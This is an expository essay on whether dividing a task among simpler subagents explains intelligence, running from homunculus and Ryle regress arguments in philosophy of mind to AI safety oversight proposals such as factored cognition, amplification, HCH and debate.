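# Does dividing a task among weaker subagents explain intelligence or only move it?

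## Two ways of dividing intelligence into parts

In the philosophy of mind, a homunculus (Latin for "little man") is a part of a mind that a theory describes as if it were itself an agent that sees, decides or understands. The textbook example is a theory of vision in which light forms a picture on the retina, nerves carry signals from the retina into the brain, and a little man in the brain looks at the picture and recognises what is in it. Philosophers use this example to warn that when an explanation of intelligence relies on a part that "reads", "checks" or "chooses", that part may already have the intelligence being explained. Some proposals in AI safety raise the same doubt about whether dividing intelligence into parts explains it or only moves it, because they split a question that is too hard for one person or AI model into easier questions for many.

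### The little man who watches the picture

Suppose a theory has to explain how a person, given a pattern of light, sees a cup on a table. If the theorist says that the little man looks at the picture when it reaches the brain and sees the cup, then the little man is doing the job that needed explaining. If he sees the way the person does, he has his own lens and retina, a second picture forms inside his head, and a smaller man must look at that one. Stopping the series at the fifth little man doesn't help, because the theory still hasn't explained how any of the five sees. If the little man sees in some other way, then that other way is the explanation of vision, and the theorist could have applied it to the whole person and left the little man out.

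Discharging a homunculus means replacing it with an account that assumes no intelligence in it. Relocating an ability means attributing it to a part of the person instead of the whole person without explaining how the part does it, as in the cup example.

In *Optics*, René Descartes denies that people see by means of a picture's resemblance to the object, "as if there were yet other eyes within our brain", though he is often blamed for the idea of a little man in the head. *Through the Eyes of Descartes* recounts the philosopher Daniel Dennett's argument that anyone who equates consciousness with inner images needs a spectator to watch them, then another spectator inside the first. Descartes is supposed to have postulated such a spectator. He does accept that the retinal picture passes into the brain and still somewhat resembles the object, but he holds that movements in the nerves act directly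 on the soul and give it sensations. He also points out that the pictures in the eye usually contain only ovals and rhombuses when people see circles and squares, so seeing a shape cannot consist of copying it from the picture.

Descartes got rid of the inner eye, but he still leaves the seeing itself to the soul. He observes that a person can judge how far away something is with one eye by looking at it from two positions in turn. The mind then works out the distance from the two angles and the length of the line between the positions, by a kind of reasoning that Descartes compares to a surveyor's.

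The same difficulty arises outside vision. In LibreTexts' *Architectures against Homunculi*, Michael Dawson quotes the philosopher Jerry Fodor's parody of an account of how people tie their shoes, in which they notify a little man in the head, who does it for them. Dawson shows that computational explanations can fail in the same way. Suppose a psychologist finds that some ability runs in three steps, and later that the first step consists of four smaller ones. If each of the four needs the same sort of explanation as the step they replaced, the psychologist now has four steps to explain instead of one. The usual remedy, which Dawson adopts, is to require that each part be simpler than the ability it helps to explain, until the parts are simple enough for a machine to replace.

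### Ryle's regress

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle arrived at a closely related regress by thinking about skill. In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, Ryle (1945) attacked the doctrine that an act is intelligent only because an inner act of thinking accompanies and steers it. On this view, a chef silently recites the recipe before cooking, and a chess player runs through the relevant maxims before moving. Ryle objects that thinking about what to do can also be done well or badly. If every intelligent act got its intelligence from an earlier intelligent act of thinking, that earlier act would need another before it, and so on, so no intelligent act could ever begin. He compares this to borrowing money, which is impossible if nobody has any to lend.

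Ryle (1949), in *The Concept of Mind*, describes two points at which the regress arises. First, a hero about to swim out to a drowning man has to think of a maxim that bears on the situation, out of thousands available to him, and not a cooking recipe or a rule of formal logic. Picking out the relevant maxim already takes good sense. Second, he has to apply that general maxim to a particular situation. A soldier does not become a shrewd general by agreeing with Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, and a further maxim about how to apply maxims would itself need applying. The 1945 address makes the same point with a pupil, borrowed from Lewis Carroll, who understands an argument's premises and conclusion but cannot see that the conclusion follows. His teacher adds the premise that if the other premises are true, so is the conclusion. The pupil accepts it and still does not see. The teacher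 could go on adding premises forever, because the pupil lacks the ability to draw an inference, which a premise cannot supply.

One of Ryle's arguments in the address is especially close to the problem of the little man. Suppose a go-between in the mind turns principles into action. It has to grasp principles, as the intellect does, and also move the body, as impulses do, but the doctrine treats these as incompatible. So the go-between must itself split into a part that contemplates, a part that executes and a part that reconciles the two. The reconciler then faces the same problem the go-between did, so the division leaves the whole problem in one of the three parts.

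Ryle concluded that "intelligently" describes how a person does something, not a second, hidden performance. Similarly, dancing gracefully involves no extra movements.

Philosophers still dispute how much the regress refutes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* reconstructs one version that assumes both that a person can use a piece of knowledge only by contemplating it and that contemplating is an action that itself draws on know-how. Carl Ginet rejected the first assumption with the example of someone leaving a room, who turns the doorknob automatically and so uses the knowledge that this opens the door without contemplating anything. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson questioned the second, suggesting that perhaps only intentional actions draw on know-how, and that a thought can cross the mind unintentionally. Stanley also argued that if using knowledge of facts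 takes a further act, using a skill should too, so the regress would also threaten Ryle's own view. Ryle's defenders answer that applying the right maxim can be intelligent even when nobody intends it, which restarts the regress. The argument is strongest against the view that a mind must always deliberate before it acts, and it needs more support against subtler versions of the doctrine.

### When a regress does harm

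Philosophers call an infinite regress vicious when it counts against the theory that generates it, and benign otherwise. Which it is can depend on what else is known about the subject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* compares two regresses with much the same structure. Every natural number has a successor, which is a new natural number with its own successor, and this is not considered a problem. If every event has an earlier event as its cause, the series is also endless, but there is good evidence that past time is finite. If there is also a shortest time in which anything can change, a finite past cannot contain endlessly many successive events.

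Whether a regress is a problem can also depend on what the theory was for. In the entry's example, Anne has a bag of sugar because she borrowed it from Breanna, who borrowed it from Craig, who borrowed it from Devi, and so on without end. Each person's sugar has an explanation, but nothing explains why there is any sugar in the chain at all. The philosophers Ricki Bliss and Graham Priest think that such a series may be harmless so long as nobody expected an answer to that larger question. Priest imagines an endless row of objects in which each becomes active only if the one before it is active. They might all be active or all be passive, and nothing within the row determines which. Bob Hale distinguishes two kinds of regress. There is a gap when one item's having the property explains why the next has it, as with the borrowed sugar. If each item has the property but something else does the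 explaining, there may be no gap.

By these standards the little man fails, because the theory relies entirely on his seeing to explain the person's seeing, and the theorist wanted to know how anything made of nerves and tissue could see in the first place. Ryle's regress is harmful for a simpler reason. Acts take time, so a person who had to complete endlessly many acts of thinking before the first move would never make it. Dawson treats the two regresses as one problem, but the first keeps an explanation from being completed, while the second keeps an action from starting. *What's Wrong with Infinite Regresses?* (Nolan, 2001) adds that some regresses, such as a world resting on an endless tower of turtles, are bad merely because they are extravagant, and that judging them means weighing their drawbacks against their benefits. Little men inside little men are extravagant too, but that is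 a less serious problem than their failure to explain seeing.

### Dividing a question among weak agents

AI safety researchers became interested in dividing thinking into parts for a practical reason. A person who trains an AI system has to judge its work, which is difficult when the system can do things the person cannot. Scalable oversight is the study of how a weaker judge, usually a human, can still evaluate a stronger system's output, often with help from other AI systems.

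Paul Christiano, who proposed several of these methods, gives a small example of dividing a question into easier ones. Someone wants to know whether table salt or table sugar dissolves better in water. They ask a question-answering system, A, which replies that it does not know. So they ask an easier question, how to quantify solubility in water, and A replies that you measure how much of a substance dissolves in a fixed quantity of water. They ask how much salt will dissolve in a litre, and A answers 360 grams. They ask the same about sugar, and A answers 2 kilograms. The person compares the figures and concludes that sugar is about six times as soluble as salt.

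The person has built a very small task tree. In a task tree, a question is divided into subquestions, which may be divided again, and the answers are combined on the way back up. An agent at a particular place in the tree is a node, so the person is the top node and the three calls to A are three nodes below. Everything else about the tree is its organisation: how the question is divided, which node gets which piece, and how the answers are combined. Organisation matters even in a tree this small, because the second and third questions make sense only given the answer to the first. The person could not have sent all three at once without already knowing what to measure.

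Factored cognition is the hypothesis that hard thinking in general can be divided into small, mostly independent pieces of work. *Factored Cognition*, a page by Ought, a research organisation that set out to study the idea, describes a thought experiment in which the reader has fifteen minutes for a task and 100 assistants. Each assistant is as capable and motivated as the reader, has fifteen minutes of their own, and returns an answer instantly. The assistants add 25 hours of thinking, and giving each of them 100 assistants adds another 2,500 hours. But no one thinks about anything for longer than fifteen minutes, and it is an open question how much thousands of hours of thinking can achieve in such short pieces. Ought asks which tasks, if any, would stay out of reach however many layers one added.

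Amplification means using many calls to a weak agent to build a slower but better system. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Evan Hubinger (2020) writes Amp(M) for the procedure in which a human answers a question with access to a model M. In the solubility example, M is A, and Amp(M) is the person and A together. Amplified systems are slow and expensive, so the next step is distillation, which means training one fast model to imitate the amplified system. The new model then replaces M, the human uses it to answer harder questions, and the cycle repeats. A formal theory of amplification would have to explain how far this repetition can improve on a weak starting model.

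The ideal limit of the cycle is called HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH", a name that Hubinger credits to Christiano. In HCH, a person has a machine that answers any question exactly as that person would if they had the machine. The person is in effect consulting a copy of themselves, who can consult further copies, and so on without limit. HCH is the target of the training, but no one could build it. By Hubinger's account, training would reach it only with infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite time.

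HCH appears in its own definition, so it has the form of a regress, and the tests for whether a regress is harmful apply to it. If every copy only passed the question down and the answer back up, any answer would satisfy the definition, much as Priest's row could be all active or all passive. Some copies therefore have to answer from their own knowledge or do some of the reasoning themselves. HCH assumes they can, because each copy is a competent human.

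A rival method called debate can also use a tree of questions and subquestions. Beth Barnes, who worked on debate, explained the connection on the podcast AXRP (2021). Two AI models argue over an answer in front of a human judge, and Barnes suggests thinking of the models as having the tree in their heads. The argument follows a single path down the tree until it reaches a claim that a human can check. The hope is that checking one path, chosen by opponents, is enough to judge the whole tree.

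### Explanation, ability and trust

Three questions are easy to confuse here. Does dividing a mind or a task into parts explain what intelligence is? Can the parts, suitably organised, do things that none of them can do alone? If each part is reliable, or someone has checked it, is that a good reason to rely on the final answer?

The salt and sugar example shows how much the answers can differ. A could not answer the question alone, but a person using A could, so the pair had an ability that A lacked, though the person supplied the plan and the comparison. The example does not explain intelligence, because it starts with a system that can handle English questions about chemistry and a person who can reason. Christiano did not offer it as an explanation. The method also does not guarantee a trustworthy result. If A had given 3,600 grams for salt, the same sensible questions and correct comparison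 would have produced the wrong winner.

Hubinger assesses HCH's safety separately from its capability, and a tree of humans could have either without the other. He thinks its safety depends on which humans are in the tree and what policy they follow, while whether it is capable enough depends on whether a person can always break a task they cannot solve into easier ones. He mentions flashes of insight as something the tree might fail to reproduce. In a later primer, also titled *Factored Cognition*, Ought argues for division largely on the grounds that it helps people supervise. When people can understand how a task breaks down, they can supervise the steps of the reasoning, but with a system optimised from end to end they can judge only the final results.

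Philosophers have mostly argued about explanation, and AI researchers about ability and trust, so an objection that defeats a proposal in one debate may be irrelevant in the other. Ryle's regress would apply to a scheme for dividing work among competent people only if someone offered the scheme as an account of what their competence consists in. Similarly, a complete theory of vision in terms of parts too simple to see anything would not help an overseer decide whether to believe a particular answer. But both debates are affected if some node has to understand the whole problem before it can divide it. That node looks a good deal like the little man, and an overseer has as much reason as a philosopher to want to know whether it is there.

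## The case that intelligence can be explained by ever simpler parts

Homuncular functionalism is the view that we can explain a mental ability as the work of a team of simpler homunculi, each of those as a team of still simpler ones, and so on down to parts that need no intelligence. The philosopher William Lycan used the name for a strategy that Dennett and others had already worked out. Its defenders agree that a little man who does all the seeing explains nothing about sight, but they think the mistake is giving him the whole job.

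### From one little man to a committee

The psychologist Fred Attneave made an early version of this point in 1961. Nizami (2017), in *Reductionism ad absurdum*, quotes him as holding that a regress is a problem only for theorists who try to make the homunculus do everything. Attneave allowed homunculi nested inside one another, as long as each performs some functions that the next one in does not. If a brain has finitely many functions, the nesting has to end.

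Attneave's condition does not, however, settle how much the innermost homunculus must still do. A theorist could take away the detection of colours, edges and movement, layer by layer, and still leave the innermost homunculus to recognise the cup, which was the hard part. Nizami, who thinks the scheme fails, objects among other things that neurons do not sit inside other neurons, so homunculi made of neurons cannot be nested. This objection matters less than it seems, because one function can be part of another even when the cells that perform them lie side by side. In Nizami's own example of an army, a platoon belongs to a company without standing inside it.

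Fodor (1968), in *The Appeal to Tacit Knowledge in Psychological Explanation*, offered a replacement for the homunculus. Stich and Nichols call this perhaps the earliest philosophical account of the strategy of dividing a task among simpler subagents. Fodor defended a serious theory with a comic story about a little man who ties people's shoes. When someone wants to tie a shoe, the little man takes the volume on shoe-tying from his library, reads an instruction and presses the button for it, which sets off the cogs and levers that move the hand. Taking hold of a lace is complicated too, so Fodor adds a foreman for grasping laces, who supervises workers who look for traces of shoelace or bend the fingers of the left hand.

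Fodor replies to the charge that this explains nothing by saying that the theory's explanatory power lies in the instructions. The little man is only a "representative pro tem", a temporary stand-in for mechanisms that apply the instructions but that psychologists cannot yet describe. Fodor admits that he knows of no correct theory of those mechanisms, and putting a little man on the diagram makes that gap visible.

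Fodor's library also gives him an answer to Ryle's regress. It has a pamphlet on speaking Latin but none on speaking Latin fluently. If speaking Latin well were a separate activity with its own instructions, doing that activity well would require further instructions, and so on. Fodor therefore agrees with Ryle that doing something intelligently is a way of doing it, but he still holds that the instructions help to explain how the person does it. The pamphlets are less help with Ryle's point about picking the relevant maxim, since the little man still has to choose the right pamphlet.

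In *Brainstorms*, first published in 1978, Dennett (1981) describes Fodor's gap as a debt. A theorist who calls something in the brain a signal or a command takes out a "loan of intelligence", because a signal is useless without something that can read it. The theorist repays the loan by finding the reader and analysing it into parts that do not read. The behaviourist B. F. Skinner and the philosopher W. V. Quine refused to take out such loans, but Dennett thinks they can be useful. For example, he predicts that if someone asked a thousand American mathematicians for seven times five, more than nine hundred would answer thirty-five. The prediction is safe, but it relies on the mathematicians' competence and does not explain how any of them gets the answer.

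Dennett's model for explaining intelligence without presupposing it is the AI programmer. Someone who wants a computer to understand questions in English first divides the job into smaller tasks, such as recognising questions and telling subjects from predicates. The resulting flow chart is full of "evaluators" and "overseers", each of them a homunculus. The programmer then divides each homunculus into several less clever ones, and stops when they only have to add, subtract or pick the larger of two numbers, at which point a machine can replace them. In his first book, Dennett had mocked theories that replace the little man in the head with a committee, but in *Brainstorms* he calls that mockery "a big mistake".

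Figdor, in *The Fallacy of the Homuncular Fallacy*, states the three conditions that this kind of explanation has to meet:

- The parts' abilities must differ from the ability of the whole.
- They must also be simpler than it.
- The division must continue until no part needs any intelligence.

Lycan describes the members of the team as "individually more specialized and less talented" than the person they make up. Requiring only that the parts' abilities differ from the person's would be too weak. A theory that explained someone's skill at chess by an inner part equally skilled at go would meet that condition and explain nothing. Requiring only that the parts be simpler would not be enough either, because a theorist who stopped at a fairly simple reader of signals would still have to explain reading. Figdor and Sober (1982, *Why Must Homunculi Be So Stupid?*) both reject these conditions.

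### Multiplication, down to the switches

Arithmetic is a good test of the strategy because the full breakdown into subtasks is short enough to follow. Suppose a clerk can multiply any two whole numbers, and the problem is to explain how the clerk multiplies 27 by 4.

A clerk who can only add, subtract one and recognise zero can still work out 27 times 4. The clerk writes down a total of 0 and sets a counter to 4. If the counter is at 0, the clerk stops and reports the total. If not, the clerk adds 27 to the total, subtracts 1 from the counter and checks it again. The total goes to 27, 54, 81 and then 108, when the counter reaches 0. None of the parts can multiply any more, and the clerk may never have heard of multiplication. The organisation has gained a loop, a counter that sets how many times the clerk repeats it, and a test for stopping. Without the test, the clerk would add each 27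 correctly but never stop.

This clerk can still add any two numbers. We can replace them with one who can only look things up in a table of 200 rows, one for each pair of digits from 0 to 9, with or without a carry. To add 81 and 27, the new clerk starts in the right-hand column with 1, 7 and no carry, and the table gives 8 with no carry. The next column has 8 and 2, and the table gives 0, carry 1. The third column has only the carry, so the clerk treats the blanks as zeros and gets 1, which makes the answer 108. The new clerk doesn't need to grasp how large the numbers are, and treats the 8 and 2 in the tens column as eight and two, though they stand for eighty and twenty. The organisation now includes the order of the columns, the carry, a rule for when to stop, and a notation in which a digit's position determines its value. Similar tables would let the clerk take 1 from the counter and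 check whether it has reached 0.

The clerk still has to recognise ten different digits and find the right row. In binary notation, which uses only 0 and 1, the table shrinks to eight rows, because the two digits and the carry each have only two possible values. In every row, the digit to write is 1 when an odd number of the three inputs are 1, and the new carry is 1 when at least two are.

Five logic gates can replace this table. A logic gate is a device whose output depends in a fixed way on its inputs. An AND gate's output is 1 only if both inputs are 1, an OR gate's if at least one is, and an XOR ("exclusive or") gate's if exactly one is. If a and b are the digits and c is the carry from the column before, then

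digit to write = (a XOR b) XOR c

new carry = (a AND b) OR (c AND (a XOR b))

Five gates are enough because one gate can supply "a XOR b" to both lines. When a and b are both 1 and there is no carry, a XOR b is 0, so the digit to write is 0. But a AND b is 1, so the new carry is 1. The result is 10, which is two in binary. In binary, 81 is 1010001 and 27 is 11011. Seven groups of five gates, each sending its carry to the next, add these to get 1101100, which is 108. The parts no longer look anything up, and the organisation now includes the binary code and the wiring.

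A logic gate contains no subagent that needs to be replaced with simpler ones. Two switches one after the other on a wire make an AND gate, because current gets through only if both are closed. Two switches side by side make an OR gate, and the pair of switches that control a staircase light from the top and the bottom can serve as an XOR gate. If the switches are operated by current, as relays and transistors are, the output of one gate can control the next, and the laws of electricity explain how the whole circuit works.

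One little man still remains, the one who reads the instructions for when to add and when to stop, just as Fodor's little man reads the book on shoelaces. Wiring can replace him too. OR gates can combine the counter's digits into a single output that is 1 as long as any digit is 1. A circuit that gives off regular pulses triggers each round of addition, but an AND gate lets the pulses through only while that output is 1. When the counter reaches 0, the pulses are cut off and the adding stops. Nothing in the machine reads the instructions any more, although an engineer could work them out from the wiring.

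### Which divisions explain anything

In *Functional analysis* (1975), the philosopher Robert Cummins distinguished two ways of explaining what something can do. One is to apply a general law. Archimedes' principle, for example, explains why an object less dense than water rises when released under water. The other is to break an ability down into other abilities that add up to it when exercised in an organised way. A factory line can make a product because its workers and machines each do their own task, in a certain order. Cummins calls this organisation a program, meaning only that someone could write it as a program or draw it as a flow chart. Ideally, the analysis continues until general laws explain the remaining abilities, as they do for a simple switch.

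The textbook chapter *Using Functional Analysis to Explain Cognition* relies on this last step to end Ryle's regress, and its example of colour vision shows how long the step can take. In the nineteenth century, Hermann von Helmholtz analysed colour vision into three kinds of nerve fibre, sensitive to red, green and blue. The theory accounted well for colour mixing and colour blindness, but Helmholtz admitted that he had no anatomical basis for it. Researchers could not explain the three detectors physically until they had twentieth-century methods. An analysis can therefore be useful for decades before anyone can explain its simplest parts physically.

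Some divisions are hardly worth making. Cummins gives the example of the noise that blood circulation makes. Each part of the circulatory system makes its own sound, and the sounds combine into a characteristic overall noise, but this only explains a noise by smaller noises. Cummins proposes that the interest of an analysis is roughly proportional to how much less sophisticated the parts' abilities are than the ability being analyzed, how different in type they are from it, and the relative sophistication of the program that joins them. The third depends on the first two, because "the greater the gap in sophistication and type", the more sophisticated the program that closes it has to be.

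The clerks illustrate each criterion. To multiply 27 by 4, one clerk can double 27 and a second can double the result. This division explains very little, because the clerks are still multiplying and there is almost no organisation. Repeated addition explains more, because adding is simpler than multiplying, though it is still arithmetic and needs only a short loop to produce multiplication. An AND gate does no arithmetic, and building multiplication from such gates takes the binary code, the chain of carries, the counter and the pulses. Such analyses appeal to Cummins in psychology because they might show how a capacity to store ones and zeros can be turned into a capacity to solve logic problems and recognise patterns.

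Cummins's criteria concern how sophisticated the program is, not how much work it does. Multiplying 27 by 4,000 takes a thousand times as many additions as multiplying it by 4, but the loop is the same. An absurdly roundabout program would also explain no more than a neat one, even if it were more complicated. Cummins gives no way to measure sophistication, and he accepts that worthwhile and pointless analyses differ in degree. His criteria rank clear cases like these well, but they do not determine when a part is simple enough to end the analysis there, which is why homuncular functionalists also require that the lowest parts need no intelligence.

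### Discharged or relocated

At each step of the multiplication example, the parts became simpler but their organisation became more complex. A sceptic could say that the ability to multiply has only moved from the clerk to the wiring diagram.

Defenders can grant that the ability to multiply has only moved into the organisation of the parts. They object to such a move only when the ability goes unexplained in its new place, as it does with the little man. Here, someone can write down the organisation in full. Anyone who follows the loop can predict that the machine will produce 108, and what would happen if the counter started at 3 or the connection that passes on a carry broke. Nothing about how the machine multiplies is left to explain. On this view, an organisation that someone can write down in full is itself the explanation. This is why Fodor could locate his theory's explanatory power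 in the instructions, and why Cummins describes the program as taking on more of the "explanatory burden" as the parts become simpler.

Dennett adds the test of whether the program runs. A human reader may fill in a step the theorist forgot, but a computer will not, so Dennett concludes that a working program has no homunculi left in it. He thinks AI has in this way solved simple cases of what he calls Hume's Problem, the regress of inner spectators extended to inner representations of every kind. His answer is that a representation in a more convenient form can have a less clever interpreter. The raw pattern of light on the retina would need a very capable interpreter, while a heavily processed version would not. The arithmetic example shows the same trade-off, since binary notation cut the table from 200 rows to eight but lengthened 108 from three digits to seven. Simple interpreters are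 also less versatile, as with the seven groups of gates, which can only add, and only up to a certain size.

A working program shows only that unintelligent parts can do what the program actually does, and it is easy to overestimate what that is. Dennett discusses SHRDLU, Terry Winograd's program for moving coloured blocks around an imaginary table. When someone asked why it had done something, the program could trace the reason back through several earlier moves and then answer, "Because you asked me to." Winograd had stored that whole sentence for the program to use in such cases. A child who said it could also have said that somebody else had asked, or that they felt like it. SHRDLU made real progress on how a system can take directions, plan and keep track of changes, but it did not show how simpler parts could produce the understanding of requests that its answer suggested.

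A working program may also reach its results differently from people. Dennett claims, at minimum, that a successful program shows that a machine can in principle have the ability. Cognitive psychologists collect evidence about timing, errors and intermediate results before they conclude that people follow a particular procedure. For example, someone who multiplied by repeated addition should take about twice as long to work out 27 times 8 as 27 times 4.

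The defenders' answer also depends on what counts as a description of the organisation. *Mother Nature versus the Walking Encyclopedia* (Dennett, 1989) describes artificial neural networks in which one unit is always active when the subject is dogs, so it looks like the network's symbol for a dog, while other units match no category. Disabling the apparent dog symbol barely affects the network's ability to distinguish dogs, but the network stops working if the units that look like symbols are kept and the ones that look like noise are disabled. Such a network runs on a computer, so it contains no homunculus, and its makers could print out every connection. But the printout would not explain how the network recognises dogs in the way that the loop explains how the machine multiplies. A system can therefore run without a homunculus and still be unexplained. The defenders need a description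 of the organisation that a person can follow, and a complete list of the parts and connections may not provide one.

The origin of the parts' organisation also needs explaining. A full account of how an adding machine works doesn't explain how people invented place-value notation and carrying. Dennett treats this as a separate problem. He wants to explain human intelligence by how people are built, and to use natural selection, which needs no intelligent designer, to explain how they came to be built that way. He suggests that something similar happens within one brain, where one process produces candidate solutions and another selects among them, as in the AI programs called generate-and-test. He grants that the idea that all learning works this way needs more support.

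Multiplication is also an unusually favourable case, because people had written procedures for it long before anyone built a machine to carry them out, whereas no one has such a procedure for understanding a joke. Dennett argues that the strategy applies more widely because a psychological theory must not assume the intelligence it is supposed to explain. Its most basic parts must then follow procedures that need no intelligence, the sort that "any fool can do". According to Church's Thesis, a widely accepted hypothesis about computation, a very simple idealised computer can carry out any such procedure. So a psychologist gains nothing by rejecting mechanism unless Church's Thesis is false. The argument strongly limits what a successful explanation of intelligence could look like, but it does not establish that every mental ability has such an explanation. John Searle doubts that even the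 adding machine is free of homunculi, since in his view voltages are digits only to someone who interprets them that way.

### Neurons with interests of their own

By 1989 Dennett had come to think his pyramid of homunculi was too tidy to be a good model of a brain, a point he credits to Douglas Hofstadter. Every homunculus in it has a definite job and nothing is wasted. To design something so efficient, a designer would have to foresee in detail the problems it would meet. He concluded that such systems have "too much intelligence implicated in their design at the lower levels". Dennett, the strategy's best-known defender, was thus worried that this version of it moved intelligence into the design. Evolution has no foresight, and he expected it to work more like the organisers of a party who give a job to whoever turns up.

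In *Competition in the brain*, Dennett (2008) wrote that he had stopped the finite regress of homunculi at least one step too early. He still thought his account from the 1970s was "basically right", but he regretted the words "committee" and "machine". A computer supplies power to its circuits however well or badly they perform. Neurons, as Dennett now saw them, have to compete for energy and raw materials, and they do better by becoming influential in their networks. He borrowed the phrase "selfish neurons" from the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung. He did not mean that neurons are conscious in any rich sense, and he compared them to yeast.

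So the regress stayed finite but ended at a lower level. In Dennett's 2017 book *From Bacteria to Bach and Back*, quoted in *The Discontinuity of Levels in Cognitive Science* (Gessell and De Brigard, 2018), the parts that a machine could replace are proteins and other structures inside the neuron. Dennett describes the neurons themselves as more enterprising than the obedient clerks he had once imagined.

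The change makes more of the explanation depend on how the parts are organised. Suppose the clerks with the digit table were paid for every row they looked up and had to bid against each other for columns. Each clerk could be as limited as before, but a chart of who adds what would no longer be enough to explain why the answers are right. The explanation would also have to cover how the clerks are paid and why trying to earn more leads them to add correctly.

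Gessell and De Brigard argue that the revision strains Dennett's original method. Neurons are more complicated than switches. They can pass signals through direct physical links as well as across synapses, release chemicals that influence whole circuits, and seem able to carry signals about more than one stimulus at a time. If a neuron is best described as an agent with goals, then goals return at a level where the original method was supposed to have eliminated them. The neuron's goals may also have little to do with the job a psychologist assigns to it. A psychologist working from the top down might divide memory into encoding and retrieval, while a neuroscientist working up from the cells might find that a certain network predicts whether some property is present. That property may not fit anywhere in the psychologist's division of memory. A researcher who measured the network's activity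 would then not know which description to use to interpret it.

The property in this argument is hypothetical, and Gessell and De Brigard present the mismatch as a possibility. They also consider the reply that Dennett has only found a lower bottom level. That reply is enough to defend the claim that intelligence rests on unintelligent parts, because a protein is no more intelligent than a switch. It does less to support Dennett's advice from the 1970s to find the parts by starting with a whole ability and dividing it. He argued that there are too many neurons, interacting in too complicated a way, to start with them. Working down from multiplication and up from the switches leads to the same diagram because an engineer chose the switches for that job. Since no one chose the neurons, a division of memory into jobs could be a good design for a memory and still be wrong about the brain.

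## The case that simpler parts leave intelligence unexplained

If psychologists divide memory into the wrong jobs, they can try a different division. Several critics make the more basic objection that even a division that fitted the brain perfectly would leave its intelligence unexplained, because the theory would still rely on the intelligence of someone, such as the person who interprets the parts or the person who designed them.

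### The reader outside the machine

The adding machine seemed to have no little man left in it once wiring had replaced the one who read the instructions. Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, argues that there is still one, standing outside the machine. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Computing means manipulating symbols, such as 0 and 1, according to rules.
2. Physics alone does not make anything a symbol. A voltage has a certain size whether or not anyone is there, but it is a 1 only if someone treats it as a 1.
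3. So a circuit computes only in relation to someone who treats its states as symbols.
4. Dividing the circuit into simpler parts does not remove this person, because even the simplest part handles 0s and 1s only in relation to them.

This causes no trouble for an ordinary computer, because the user does the interpreting. But a brain has no user, so Searle thinks that psychologists who say it computes are treating it as if someone inside were using it. Defenders of the computer model admit that nothing in a circuit corresponds directly to multiplying six by eight, and that the circuit only manipulates 0s and 1s. Searle replies that they should admit the same about the 0s and 1s. He also points out that someone could describe a nail as computing how far to go into a board from the force of the hammer and the density of the wood, but that this would not help anyone understand hammering.

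Searle argues that, by the textbook definition of computation, the wall behind him is running the word processor WordStar, because so many molecules are moving in it that some pattern of their movements matches the program's steps. But if the typist had pressed a different key, a word processor would have shown a different letter. Someone who finds WordStar in the wall has picked a pattern to fit one run of the program, and has no reason to think the molecules would have moved in the right way after a different keystroke. Searle mentions unpublished work by Brian Smith, Vinod Goel and John Batali that tightens the definition, for example by requiring the right causal relations among the program's states. He accepts that a tighter definition can probably exclude the wall, but he thinks someone still has to interpret the physical states as symbols.

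Two switches that let current through only when both are closed can be labelled as either an AND gate or an OR gate. If "closed" and "current" count as 1, they form an AND gate. If "closed" and "current" count as 0, the output is 1 whenever at least one switch is at 1, so they form an OR gate. Searle is therefore right that the physics does not settle which gate it is. But relabelling the switches does not change when the current flows, and no choice of labels, even a different one for each switch, can make them the XOR gate that controls a staircase light.

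An account of computation therefore needs no interpreter if it describes only which states lead to which, and which states would have followed from a different start. That explains how the adding machine gets from its first state to its last, but not what makes the last state stand for 108, which does seem to depend on the machine's users.

Defenders need some other account of what makes a brain state stand for anything. Searle asks who reads the three-dimensional description that vision produces in the vision scientist David Marr's theory. Perhaps nobody has to read it. If a brain state guides a hand to a cup's handle, the rest of the body is using that state without reading it. Searle would call this an ordinary physical process and not a computation. Homuncular functionalists can accept that, since they need the lowest parts to have no intelligence, whether or not those parts count as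 computers.

Searle accepts that mindless parts can produce a mind. He thinks that specific biological processes in the brain cause conscious experiences, and he praises a study of the frog's eye that explains its responses entirely by anatomy and physiology. His objection concerns programs, as did his earlier Chinese Room argument, in which a person follows rules for Chinese symbols without understanding them. The objection is therefore a serious problem for anyone who thinks a flow chart could explain the mind whatever the brain is made of, but much less of one for someone who uses the flow chart to find the physical parts and then explains how they work.

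### Whether part of a brain can decide anything

The neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker object to the flow chart's vocabulary. In their view, words such as "decides" and "believes" make sense when applied to people and other animals, but not to their parts. In *Reply to Professor Dennett and Professor Searle* (2006), they call this mistake the mereological fallacy, after mereology, the study of parts and wholes. They compare it to saying that an aeroplane's engines fly. Flying is an entirely mechanical process, yet only the whole aeroplane does it.

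Bennett and Hacker start from the premise that it makes sense to attribute a psychological state only to something that could show that state in its behaviour. When a small girl sees a cat run under the sofa and goes to look for it there, her behaviour shows that she thinks the cat is there. A region of her brain cannot look under the sofa, or seem puzzled when there is no cat. Bennett and Hacker conclude that saying the region believes the cat is under the sofa is nonsense, not merely false, and so cannot explain anything. If they are right, homuncular functionalism goes wrong as soon as it divides a person into evaluators and overseers, however stupid it makes them.

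Dennett agrees that no part of a brain has beliefs in the full sense. But he points out that a young child can "sort of believe" that her father is a doctor, and he thinks part of a brain can sort of believe there is an open door ahead. He thinks some brain processes are so much like guessing and deciding that scientists are justified in stretching those words to cover them. His strategy needs something like this because, if belief were all or nothing, there would be no gradual way down from a person who believes things to a switch that does not.

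Bennett and Hacker answer that the child passes some of the ordinary tests for believing that her father is a doctor. She says he is one, and she points to his office when asked where the doctor is. A part of her brain passes none of these tests. Bennett and Hacker say it sort of believes things only in the sense that a brain is sort of an ocean, because it has waves.

Bennett and Hacker also doubt that such talk explains anything. Their example is patients whose corpus callosum, the bundle of nerve fibres joining the two halves of the brain, has been severed. These patients behave strangely when experimenters show them certain pictures. Roger Sperry and Michael Gazzaniga explained this by saying that one half of the brain does not know what the other can see, so it has to invent a reason for what the left hand is doing. Bennett and Hacker argue that the cut and the different functions of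 the two halves explain part of the behaviour, and that attributing knowledge or ignorance to the halves adds nothing.

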